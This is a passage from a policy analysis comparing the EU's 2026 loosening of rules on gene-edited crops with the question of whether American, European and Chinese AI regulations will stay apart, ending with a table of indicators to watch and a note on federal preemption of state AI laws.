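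The law loosens the rules much less for the crops that started the dispute. Plants containing genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. Gene-edited plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or kill insects go automatically into the stricter category, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*. Most GM crops in the United States have these traits.

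The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the European Commission still has to write the detailed rules. Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

The EU had kept its strict rules through two decades of American complaints, and it relaxed them only for a newer and more precise technique. This counts against calling the law a race to the bottom, although the Commission did name competitiveness among its reasons. Food companies also changed sides. Many had supported stricter rules in the 1990s to calm their customers, but their trade association, FoodDrinkEurope, backed the new law in 2026. The change was probably easier because food from plants in the lighter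 category will not need a label.

### How to tell whether AI rules will stay apart

Each feature that kept the two sides apart on GM crops suggests something to look for in AI.

| Feature | In the GM dispute | What to check in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can comply only by giving up the technology | Many European shoppers wanted no GM food, however safe | Can a developer satisfy the strict rule with tests and safeguards? |
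| Firms can serve the strict market separately, or leave it | American farmers had other buyers | Do developers train a separate model for Europe, or only change its settings? How much revenue would they lose by leaving? |
| Firms adopted the technology before the rule arrived | GM seed covered most American soybean land by 2001 | Does the rule require changes to models already in wide use? |
| Public opinion differs and stays different | Far more Europeans than Americans saw a serious risk | Do answers to the same poll question in the United States, Europe and China stay far apart for years? |
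| The laxer government can stop its own regions from being stricter | Federal agencies decided, and Congress overrode Vermont | Does Congress override stricter state AI laws? |
| Two large markets lead opposite camps | Smaller countries followed the one they traded with most | Do other countries adopt binding duties like the EU's, or follow a laxer power? |

Rules can spread even when companies are able to sell a different product in each market. Carmakers could do that, but California's exhaust limits still spread because other states could copy them. American states had no comparable power over GM crops. If Congress overrode state AI laws without setting strict duties of its own, it would prevent strict AI rules from spreading between states in this way.
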